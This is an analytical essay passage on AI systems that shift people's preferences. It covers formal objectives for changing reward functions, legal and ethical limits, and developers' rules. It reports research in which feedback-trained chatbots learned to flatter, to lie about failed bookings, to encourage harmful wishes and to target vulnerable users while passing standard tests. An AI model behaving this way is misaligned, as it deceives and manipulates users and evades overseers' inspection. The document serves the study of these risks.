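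Designers could tell the AI to serve people's values as they were on a certain date. But an AI set to serve Americans' values as of 1996 would still have opposed same-sex marriage in 2021, although most Americans had come to support it. Averaging desires over time only delays the point at which the AI's objective favors a change it made. Suppose the AI serves the average of Ben's desires over the last ten years. If it makes him outgoing anyway, then five years later the quiet life averages 5 and the outgoing life 6, so the average now favors the change.

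### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of the problem. In the usual model of AI decision-making, the world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and a fixed *reward function* R(s, a, s′) scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how he evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as *s*. The same event, such as a party, can therefore score 3 under one θ and 9 under another.

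A programmer who treats θ as one more fact about the world and writes a single reward function that takes it into account still has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the programmer has chosen how to score a whole history of states, actions and θs, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed reward, so the special difficulty lies in choosing the score.

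To define influence, they compare the AI's policy, π, with an *inaction policy*, under which it always does nothing. The AI influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction),

meaning that the probabilities of the different courses his cognitive state could take are not the same as they would be under inaction. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This covers side effects as well as deliberate steering. It also counts a good teacher as an influence, and it inherits all the trouble of saying what would have happened without the AI.

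### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him some, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. The two versions of Bob score these actions differently:

| | Do nothing | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

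Suppose the AI adds up Bob's scores, judging each step by the preferences he has at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores -100 at the first step, because he still has his ordinary preferences, and +100 at every later step.

| Steps the AI plans for | Always do nothing | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

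An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore make him a believer, although ordinary Bob would hate this.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers, which makes it harder to conclude that the AI should simply ignore the believer's opinion. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes. But exercise gives her energy, and once she has it she is glad of the nudges, even the ones she gets when she is tired. Some people who would protect Bob would let the AI nudge Diana. Others would call that paternalistic, since she may just want some peace.

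No formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently. The AI needs other information. It seems relevant whether Diana installed the trainer to get her off the sofa, and whether Bob asked for any of this.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, H is the number of steps the AI plans for, Σ is the sum over those steps, and R(θ) is the score the person in cognitive state θ gives a step. All scores are expected values.

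| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI maximises | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Σ R(θₜ) | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Σ R(θ_H) | Ignores everyone the person was before the end |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Σ R(θ₀) | Can lock in the starting preferences, or make the later person miserable |
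| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been at each step under inaction | Σ R(θₜ under inaction) | Can't improve on the natural course, and can still influence him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step | Σ R(θₜ), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would be under inaction | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now | R(θₜ) for the current step only | Still allows influence that pays at once |
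| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, θ* | Σ R(θ*) | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | No single sum: every version must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

### Judging each moment as it comes

Real-time reward is probably the most natural of these, since the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time does something similar, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

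We can apply it to Ben's scores. Suppose it takes a year to make him outgoing, and during that year he has to live an outgoing life while still reserved. Over H years, leaving him alone scores 8H, while changing him scores 3 + 9(H − 1). Both total 48 after six years, and changing him scores higher over any longer period. So an AI that plans for five years leaves Ben as he is, and one that plans for ten changes him.

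Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases with two possible reward functions, where the AI can cause a permanent move from one to the other and nothing happens by chance. If the best average score after the move is higher than the best average score without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the move, because the loss from the change is limited and the gain continues indefinitely. Ben loses 5 points in the first year and gains 1 in every year after that, so the gains eventually exceed the loss.

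A defender of real-time reward could say that changing Bob is right if the scores are accurate. In the ten-step plan, the nine steps he spends as a contented believer may be worth 900 units to him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add welfare over time and compare the scores of different selves, and philosophers dispute both. They also consider whether ordinary Bob should give the change a much worse score when the AI plans further ahead, since he would lose more of his future. But the believer could then raise his own scores in response, and each would keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's.

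This is a good reason to distrust the particular numbers, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks only pleasure matters and has measured it accurately. To object to the change in that case, we have to appeal to Bob's authority over his own mind, which his scores don't measure.

### Judging by the first self or the last

Initial reward avoids this result for Ben, because reserved Ben rates each year of the outgoing life 3 and each year of the quiet life 8. We came close to recommending this objective earlier, when we suggested recording a person's desires before the AI starts.

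It works less well if the AI starts at a bad time. Suppose the AI first meets Bob when he is already a believer. It will then keep showing him conspiracy theories and convert him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every year may not help, since the AI has kept him a believer and he will give the same answer. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie likes while he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, although Charlie might have questioned them later if left alone.

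They illustrate the difference between the two objectives with a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. The player can put onions in pots or serve finished soups, and doing either task makes her like it more. Each soup needs three onions. At first she enjoys only serving. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block her way to the plates until she starts putting onions in pots, because she can handle three onions for every soup and will soon enjoy each one. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep her away from the onions, in case she starts to like them.

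An AI that maximises initial reward can even push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate being one. If the AI maximises Derek's initial reward, it makes him a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he becomes. A friend might encourage him too, but would probably stop if he begged to give it up.

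Final reward scores the whole period by the preferences the person has at the end. For Bob, the AI no longer needs to plan three steps ahead. If it shows him conspiracy theories once, he becomes a believer who scores that step at 100, whereas ordinary Bob would have scored inaction at 10. For Ben, changing him scores higher in the first year, by 9 to 8. Final reward is meant to reflect that people often understand their lives better in hindsight, but the AI can produce the judgments they make in hindsight, just as it can produce retrospective consent.

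The most common way of training chatbots resembles final reward. People read finished answers and say which they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain flattery and deception by chatbots, since whatever makes the reader approve by the end of the answer raises the score. The resemblance isn't exact, and they also compare this training to myopic reward because it usually optimizes only for the next answer.

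### Shorter plans and natural change

Changing how far ahead an AI plans can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. Long-term planning can make it worthwhile for the AI to change Ben. A myopic AI, which plans only for the next step, would leave both Ben and ordinary Bob alone, because each dislikes the first step. But some influence brings an immediate gain. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users disillusioned with later recommendations. An AI that plans further ahead can account for that disillusionment and avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. However, longer planning may also let a recommender learn how to make people addicted.

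Natural shifts reward uses the preferences Ben would have had without the AI. If his new job would have made him a little more sociable, the AI may serve those preferences rather than keep him as he is today. But this objective can still lead the AI to influence people. Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing, so the objective also rewards the AI for making him a poet.

The constrained version forbids any change to the natural course. This protects Bob, Ben and Derek, but would also stop an AI from helping someone who wants to overcome a fear. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues study, this version allows only inaction.

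### Extrapolated volition

An AI could also serve a better judge instead of Ben as he actually is or will be. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward, and they place *coherent extrapolated volition* under it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. "Coherent" means that the AI acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky was writing about all of humanity, but the idea can also apply to one person, so that θ* becomes Ben as he would be after learning and reflecting a great deal.

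This approach is attractive because the AI can't raise its score just by making the actual Ben easier to please. That holds only if the extrapolation starts from Ben as he was before the AI influenced him. If it starts from Ben as he is at the time, the AI can get a different ideal Ben by changing the actual one.

It is hard to work out what Ben would want under θ*. Carroll and colleagues point out that ideal judges of this sort may need to know everything. Nobody can put Ben in that condition and ask him, so the AI has to predict his answer. If the prediction includes how people would have grown up together, the AI also has to forecast years of cultural change in a society it is itself changing. Someone also has to choose the conditions for the prediction, as with any appeal to hypothetical consent.

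Suppose all of that goes well, and the ideal Ben would rather be outgoing. The AI would then have a reason to change the actual Ben, even though he has said no. That preference would be well worth telling him about, but he still hasn't agreed to the change.

### Letting every version object

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD so that nobody has to choose a privileged self. Let V(θ, π) be the total score that version θ of the person gives to everything the AI does under policy π. The AI may use π only if

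V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ,

where a θ is reachable if some policy could bring it about. They call such a policy *unambiguously desirable*, which gives the objective the last two letters of its name. Among these policies, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

This objective protects Ben well. Reserved Ben rates a year of outgoing life 3 instead of 8, so he can block the change, however much outgoing Ben would have enjoyed it. The AI can still influence people when all their selves approve, as they might of a good language course. This is the only one of the eight objectives that never leaves any version of the person worse off, by that version's own standards, than if the AI had done nothing.

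But this objective gives a lot of people a veto. Over ten steps, ordinary Bob scores inaction at 100, and showing him conspiracy theories even once would lower that score by 110, so the AI must do nothing. It may not nudge Diana either, because tired Diana objects.

The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person who will never exist. Suppose the AI could turn Ben into someone who hates weather forecasts. Even if it never does, that possible Ben's objection would stop the AI from telling the actual Ben that it will rain. The more ways an AI has of changing people, the more possible versions could object, so a very persuasive AI might have to say almost nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious, but they add that if a system can do nothing that all versions of a person would welcome, its developers should perhaps reconsider building it.

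The rule can also be too permissive, because it requires benefit by every standard but not permission. Suppose every version of Ben would score his life slightly higher with the small dose of the sociability drug than without it. Doing nothing is then unacceptable under the rule, because the AI can do better by every version's standard. It has to put the drug in his tea unless it can find something even better or Ben's scores already include an objection to secret drugs.

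### Where consent would enter

That last exception matters because of a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, the only way a person can express a preference about being influenced is to give a low score to the action that influences him. Ben can't say that he wouldn't mind becoming more outgoing through his own efforts but objects to the AI arranging it. They suggest using a reward function that can score changes from one θ to another, which would let him say this.

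Giving an unwanted move a low score would be useful, but a large enough gain could still outweigh it. To give Ben the decision, designers would have to make consent a condition on the policies the AI may consider. For example, they could tell the AI to maximise its objective using only policies that never change θ unless the person has first agreed to that change. The agreement would have to be an event in the history, because what Ben would say is only predicted consent.

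Requiring Ben's consent fails if the AI can influence whether he gives it. Suppose he refuses today, but a year of stories about happy, sociable people would change his mind. The rule should forbid such a campaign too, but suppose it allows storytelling as ordinary conversation. Ben rates that year 5 instead of his usual 8. With real-time reward, the AI can now expect 5 + 3 + 9(H − 2) from telling the stories, getting his consent and then changing him, compared with 8H from leaving him alone. Changing him now scores higher only if H is at least eleven years, up from seven without the consent condition, so the AI still has a reason to do it when the horizon is long enough.

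Designers could count only consent that Ben gives in a cognitive state the AI hasn't influenced. If he agrees at step *c*, they would require P(θ_c | π) = P(θ_c | inaction). That would exclude the stories, but it would also exclude Ben's consent to almost anything, because he talks to the AI most days and it has probably influenced him. Even telling him honestly that he enjoyed fourteen of his last twenty parties would invalidate his consent.

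A better approach might be to remove the AI's reward for getting a yes. Until Ben has answered, the AI could evaluate its plans as if he were certain to refuse. The year of stories would then only lose it 3 points, so it would have no reason to tell them. If Ben did agree when an independent person asked him, the AI could help. The AI could still influence him by accident. It would also have no reason to mention changes he might have welcomed, so someone else would have to raise them. This approach also assumes that developers can train an AI to plan this way, without instead producing one that has learned how to get approval.

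### What models learned from a thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), is evidence that training can produce the second kind of AI. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used about 128,000 different starting points, and each conversation lasted one or two turns.

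| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim it had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after the user tried it | To leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it |
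| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and similar ones appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues also tested what happens if most users can't be exploited in this way. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the details didn't indicate that these users were gullible. Such a model would be hard to catch, because an inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between this model and the original.

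Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Making ordinary safety examples as much as 75% of the training data didn't help much, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead.

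The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Even so, if Ben's AI wrote in its private reasoning that it was steering him for his own good, that shouldn't reassure us much.

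The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately chose settings where bad behaviour would earn good ratings. Real users may be harder to exploit, although the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude suggest that many people approve of some conversations that could undermine their judgment. The experiment also measured how models obtain approval in very short conversations and didn't test for lasting changes in anyone's preferences. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, the process became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. So there is fairly strong evidence that training on approval can teach a model to exploit people, but the claim that it would teach a model to lastingly change their preferences is still a prediction from theory.

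### Limits on how an AI may shape people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept most of the model with changing θ but think that ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful. In their view, influence is normal and unavoidable, because people form many of their preferences by interacting with other people and with tools. They therefore want to govern how an AI changes people, and to have stricter requirements for systems with more influence. Their model adds the person's beliefs and the design of the interaction, such as how the AI frames options. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

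| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The total conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays below a set level |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged at the end, stays below a set level |
| Bounded influence | His preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline, and the total of these distances over time stays within a budget |
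| Epistemic integrity | On average, factual errors that affect his preferences don't grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what he wants, the more it protects his future options |

On its own, reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the AI could satisfy it by making Ben glad. The other limits help. Suppose Ben thinks that half of the shy people who make themselves go out more are glad they did, when the true figure is 60%. If six cheerful stories persuade him that the figure is 95%, his error grows from 10 percentage points to 35, so telling them that way violates epistemic integrity. Inner coherence helps less. If Ben values kindness to strangers but avoids them, the AI could reduce the conflict by helping him talk to them or by making him care less about kindness, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two.

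Bounded influence deals with slow steering better than a limit on each conversation would. If the AI raises Ben's sociability by 0.3 points a day and the permitted distance is 5 points, it must stop after 16 days. Kanwal and Tran also intend this limit to control how fast preferences change, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of 5 points on the first day. Any lasting change also keeps using up the budget. If Ben stays 1 point above the baseline for a year, that uses 365 units, even if the AI did nothing after the first day.

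Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use.

None of the five limits depends on whether Ben agreed to the change. Coaching he asks for uses up the budget as fast as secret steering by the AI would. But designers can choose the baseline, so they could use it to account for his consent. If he has agreed to become more outgoing up to a total of 45 points, the baseline could be the course he agreed to, and the budget would limit how far the AI may depart from it. He would have to agree before the AI had influenced his answer, because otherwise the AI could change the baseline too.

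## What the law and AI developers' own rules require

The company that runs Ben's AI can't give it just any objective, because the company has to obey the law and has probably published rules of its own. We can ask whether each of these rules tests for consent or for harm. A harm test stops only changes that leave somebody worse off.

### Rights over the mind

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. In medicine and biology, it requires the person's free and informed consent, so a hospital couldn't fit Ben with a sociability device without his consent, even if he would be happier with it. Outside those fields, the article doesn't mention consent, and it is unclear what respect for someone's mental integrity involves. The Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they apply EU law,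 so Ben would find it hard to use against a company or his sister. It matters mostly as a reason to write or interpret other laws in a certain way.

Freedom of thought looks like a stronger protection. Under Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may limit how people act on their beliefs but not what they think, and they can't suspend this protection even in an emergency. Lawyers call this right absolute because no benefit can justify infringing it. But if every influence on thought infringed it, schools and advertising would be illegal, so the protection depends on which influences count as infringements. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, Ahmed Shaheed, then its expert on freedom of religion or belief, listed factors that commentators had proposed for deciding which do: whether the person consented, whether the influence was concealed, how unequal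 the parties' power was, and whether it did harm. If the AI covertly steered Ben for months, the first three factors would count against it. The harm factor might not if Ben ends up happier, and nobody has settled how to weigh the factors.

No human rights treaty yet recognises a separate right to control one's own mental processes. Some scholars have called for new "neurorights" of this kind, but Elizalde Carranza (2025), in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, thinks this debate is coming to an end, with several official bodies seeing no evident need for them. Chile put explicit protection for brain activity into its constitution in 2021, though the lawyer Colarocco, in *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, describes its implementation as uneven.

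### The harm condition in the EU's AI Act

The law that comes closest to Ben's case is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold. Germany's regulator gives the same list in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Here is how they might apply if the AI steers Ben through conversation:

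| Condition | Covert steering of Ben |
|---|---|
| Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met, because a company supplies it |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, because it tells him only the cheerful stories |
| The techniques materially distort his behaviour, or aim to, by impairing his ability to make an informed decision | Probably met, because he accepts invitations he would have refused |
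| This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | Not met if he ends up happier and nobody else suffers |

The ban's first three conditions are quite broad. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply even if nobody intended manipulation. The Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques by itself, for example because they earn approval in training. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. The Commission thinks that for a decision to be informed, the person should understand how the AI may be affecting his behaviour, which Ben doesn't.

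The harm condition removes much of this protection. The Commission mainly has in mind physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Losing control over one's own decisions probably doesn't count as significant harm by itself, because the third condition already requires an impaired decision and the harm condition would then add almost nothing. The Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly, because companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

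The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort, but the Commission doesn't consider this significant harm, because the benefits to their health outweigh it. This is close to a benefit test. The smokers may well have wanted to stop, which makes their case easier than Ben's, but the Commission's answer doesn't depend on whether they agreed to subliminal messages.

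Ben might still get some protection if the same system harms other people. Suppose covert steering makes 999 out of 1,000 users happier and causes severe depression in the other one. If the company has a million users, about 1,000 will become seriously ill. A regulator could reasonably say that significant harm is likely and ban the system, even though Ben would have been fine.

A drug or an implant is also hard to fit under the third condition, which is about decisions. Once a device has made Ben outgoing, he may be thinking clearly and know all the facts when he decides to go to parties. The device has changed what he wants without making him worse at choosing. UOC's *Neurotechnologies and their growing links to AI pose a challenge* (2026), the university's account of Elizalde Carranza's research, quotes him as saying that the Act would ban using AI and neurotechnology to "rewrite a person's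 mind". That seems right for a rewrite that does serious harm, but too confident for one that leaves the person happier.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the ban on manipulation still requires "significant harm", as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did add a ban on companies supplying AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit and informed consent. They also added a ban covering child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

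The legislators justified the image ban partly by the serious harm such images do and partly by the victim's autonomy and integrity, citing Article 3 of the Charter. The ban applies even if nobody proves harm in a particular case. So the same article of the Act will forbid an AI to make a realistic nude picture of Ben without asking him, but will probably allow it to change his temperament if the change suits him.

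The image ban also shows how legislators could write a consent rule for AI. The supplier of a system meant for making intimate images must include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people depicted. The supplier of any other system is responsible if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A ban on lasting, unconsented changes to people's traits could divide responsibility in the same way. It would be harder to apply, because an inspector can recognise an intimate image by looking at it, while a change in Ben's temperament may take months to appear and have several causes.

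Other EU rules apply even when there is no significant harm. Under consumer law, it is enough that a commercial practice is likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision he would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorted way, as with the six cheerful stories. Consumer law might protect Ben if the AI steered him into buying a more expensive subscription, but going to the street party isn't a purchase. Data protection law could limit what the company does with Ben's messages and sleep records, but it doesn't cover whether the company may change him.

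These rules also apply more readily to companies than to families. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users, so those duties normally wouldn't apply to Ben's mother and neighbours. The company would still have to take reasonable precautions to keep its chatbot from manipulating people in seriously harmful ways.

### Official advice on neurotechnology

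Several official bodies have recently issued advice on technology that acts on the nervous system, and most of it gives consent a larger role. In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. In *Mind over machine* (Lennon, 2025), the UNESCO official Dafna Feinholz worries that neurotechnology could modify people's nervous systems and allow others to manipulate them. She wants people to know that the tools are safe and that they can stop using them. *التقنيات العصبية.. هل تصبح أفكار الإنسان عارية؟*, an article in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan, reports that the recommendation rules out manipulative or deceptive uses of neural data in political campaigns, medicine and commerce.

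This is useful in Ben's case. If the AI adjusted a device that surgeons had implanted for another purpose, it would be using his neural data deceptively, even if he liked the result. The right to stop is less useful because, as with the sociability drug, Ben may not want to stop once the device has worked.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a report in August 2026 on neurotechnology in police stations, courts and prisons. According to the neurotechnology news site Inside BCI (2026), he recommends that states prohibit its compulsory or coercive use in the justice system. The ban would cover both reading the activity of the nervous system and altering it, which is called neuromodulation. Guterres also wants states to forbid using the technology for social control or to force people to conform.

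If states followed this advice, they couldn't order Colin, who has beaten up two people, to have an implant that made him less aggressive. They could still offer him one, but his consent would have to be free, prior, informed, explicit and revocable, and he would need advice from an independent lawyer of his choice. Courts would also have to examine his consent with special care, because people in custody are under pressure to agree. Similar rules apply to brain tests in India, where the Supreme Court held in 2010 that the police may not force a suspect to take one, but suspects can still agree to a test before a magistrate.

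The recommendations aren't binding, and they put consent ahead of public benefit even where the case for protecting others is strongest. They also concern how a state treats its prisoners, so they don't extend to how a family treats a quiet member. A UN official presented the report to the General Assembly on 15 October, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). The ethicist Marcello Ienca, interviewed in Moens's *UN warns against technology used to read citizens’ minds*, thinks the report extends freedom of thought beyond its classical uses.

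The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, took a different approach in September 2026. Its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers systems that combine AI with neurotechnology. The group worries that such systems could infer people's hidden mental states, personalise influence and use continuous feedback to shape how people think. It accepts that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed. It is mainly concerned with who controls the devices, data and AI models, rather than with individual decisions to use them.

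ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's recommendations, which include protecting people against "disproportionate control" when organisations use brain data in decisions with serious consequences. This recommendation is closer to Pettit's concern about domination than to either of our tests, because a person can agree to each use of his data, come to no harm, and still be under the power of whoever runs the system. The protection is a sensible addition, but "disproportionate" would need a definition before a regulator could enforce it.

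### Compulsory psychiatric treatment

The main exception to consent in current law is compulsory psychiatric treatment. Under the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, doctors may treat someone's serious mental disorder without her consent only if serious harm to her health is likely without treatment. Many countries also allow compulsory treatment to protect other people. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Sell v. United States* (2003) that the state may medicate a defendant against his will so that he can stand trial, but only if the drugs are medically appropriate, likely to work and necessary for an important public interest.

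These rules therefore combine a diagnosis with a prediction of harm or some other strong public reason. They don't always require that the patient be unable to decide, which can look odd in practice. In a 1993 English case, a patient with schizophrenia in a secure hospital had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon thought he would probably die without an amputation. He refused, and the court found that he understood the decision and forbade the hospital to amputate without his consent. Yet under mental health law, the same hospital could give him drugs for his schizophrenia even if he refused.

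The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) challenges this exception. It gives disabled people a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity on an equal basis with others and requires health care to be based on free and informed consent. In 2014, the committee that monitors the Convention concluded that forced psychiatric treatment violates it. The committee wants states to help people make their own decisions instead of letting others decide for them. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after serious effort, decisions should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not someone else's view of her best interests.

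Many states that have joined the Convention still allow compulsory treatment. Critics, including the psychologist Melvyn Freeman and his colleagues, replied in 2015 that some people in a severe episode can't make the decision even with support, and that respecting their refusal may prolong the illness that caused it. This objection is strong for someone with acute psychosis, who may want treatment both before and after the episode. It doesn't support treating a patient against her will when she is able to make the decision.

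In 2006, John Dawson and George Szmukler proposed an intermediate position, a single law for physical and mental illness under which doctors could treat a patient without consent only if the patient lacked capacity, whatever the diagnosis. This seems better than present law because it protects the patient with gangrene in the same way on both decisions. But it relies heavily on assessments of capacity, which someone who dislikes a patient's refusal can abuse.

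Nobody could lawfully compel Ben to have treatment today, because being reserved isn't a mental disorder. But that protection depends on what psychiatrists count as a disorder, and the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as one until 1973. Under the committee's approach or Dawson and Szmukler's, Ben's refusal would stand even if a future manual listed excessive reserve as a disorder.

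### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have written rules that address cases like Ben's more directly than most laws do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour it wants from them. If a person wants help with something legal that endangers only himself, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh his welfare against his autonomy, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. So if Ben asked for help becoming more outgoing, Claude could tell him it doubted he would enjoy it, and then help. If he preferred to stay at home, Claude could remind him of the fourteen parties he had enjoyed, but the decision would be his.

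Anthropic also wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass anyone's reason. As a rough check, it suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Covert steering fails this check even if its results are good. The constitution comes closer to hypothetical consent when it accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, which leaves Claude to judge what they would endorse.

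If Ben's sister asks for help changing him, she is the user and he is a third party. Anthropic wants Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. Claude could therefore help her write an honest letter asking Ben to come to more family gatherings, but shouldn't write a script for manipulating him over several months. For requests that might do harm, Claude also considers how serious and reversible the harm would be and whether the people at risk have consented. The constitution's short list of things Claude must never do includes helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but not changing someone's traits without consent. In the terms we used for decision rules, Ben's protection is therefore more like a heavy penalty than a side constraint.

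Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company updated several times in 2025, the model may respectfully raise concerns when a user's request seems to conflict with his own aims, but must leave the decision to him. OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. Telling Ben only six cheerful stories would be selective emphasis, but it is arguable whether the rule forbids it, because the agenda is his family's rather than the model's own.

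OpenAI has a general commitment not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy, and this applies to requests to influence somebody else. A secret programme designed for one man sounds targeted. But OpenAI's more detailed rules are mainly about political manipulation, and a model would have to judge when a sister's encouragement becomes manipulation.

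In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that would reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. DeepMind would then have to review its safeguards before releasing the model. The framework contains no instructions for the model about what to do when Ben or his sister asks for something. And since it covers only severe harm, an AI that changed one man, or even a million, and left them content might never reach the threshold.

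The companies can rewrite these documents, and Ben can't sue because a chatbot failed to follow them. Writing down a rule also doesn't ensure that a model obeys it. In an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a chatbot that had already gone through safety training learned to exploit vulnerable users when doing so got good ratings.

### How the rules apply to Ben

The last column of this table is for the case where the AI steers Ben over months of conversation without telling him, and he ends up happier.

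| Rule | Force | Main test | Covert steering that makes Ben happier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 3 | Binds EU bodies, and states applying EU law | Respect for integrity, with consent in medicine | No clear rule for a company |
| Freedom of thought | Binds states | Absolute, but with an unsettled boundary | Unclear |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Binds companies | Impaired decisions and significant harm | Probably allowed |
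| AI Act, ban on intimate images | Binds companies from December 2026 | Consent | Not covered |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Advice to states | Consent and no manipulation | Not covered without neurotechnology |
| Guterres's report | Advice to states | Consent and no coercion | Not covered outside the justice system |
| European Group on Ethics | Advice to the Commission | Control over people | Not covered without neurotechnology |
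| Compulsory treatment laws | Bind doctors and courts | Disorder, usually with a risk of harm | Not covered |
| Disability Convention | Binds states that have joined | Consent, as its committee reads it | Not covered |
| Anthropic's constitution | Company's own rule | Legitimate influence, then a weighing of harms | Against the rules |
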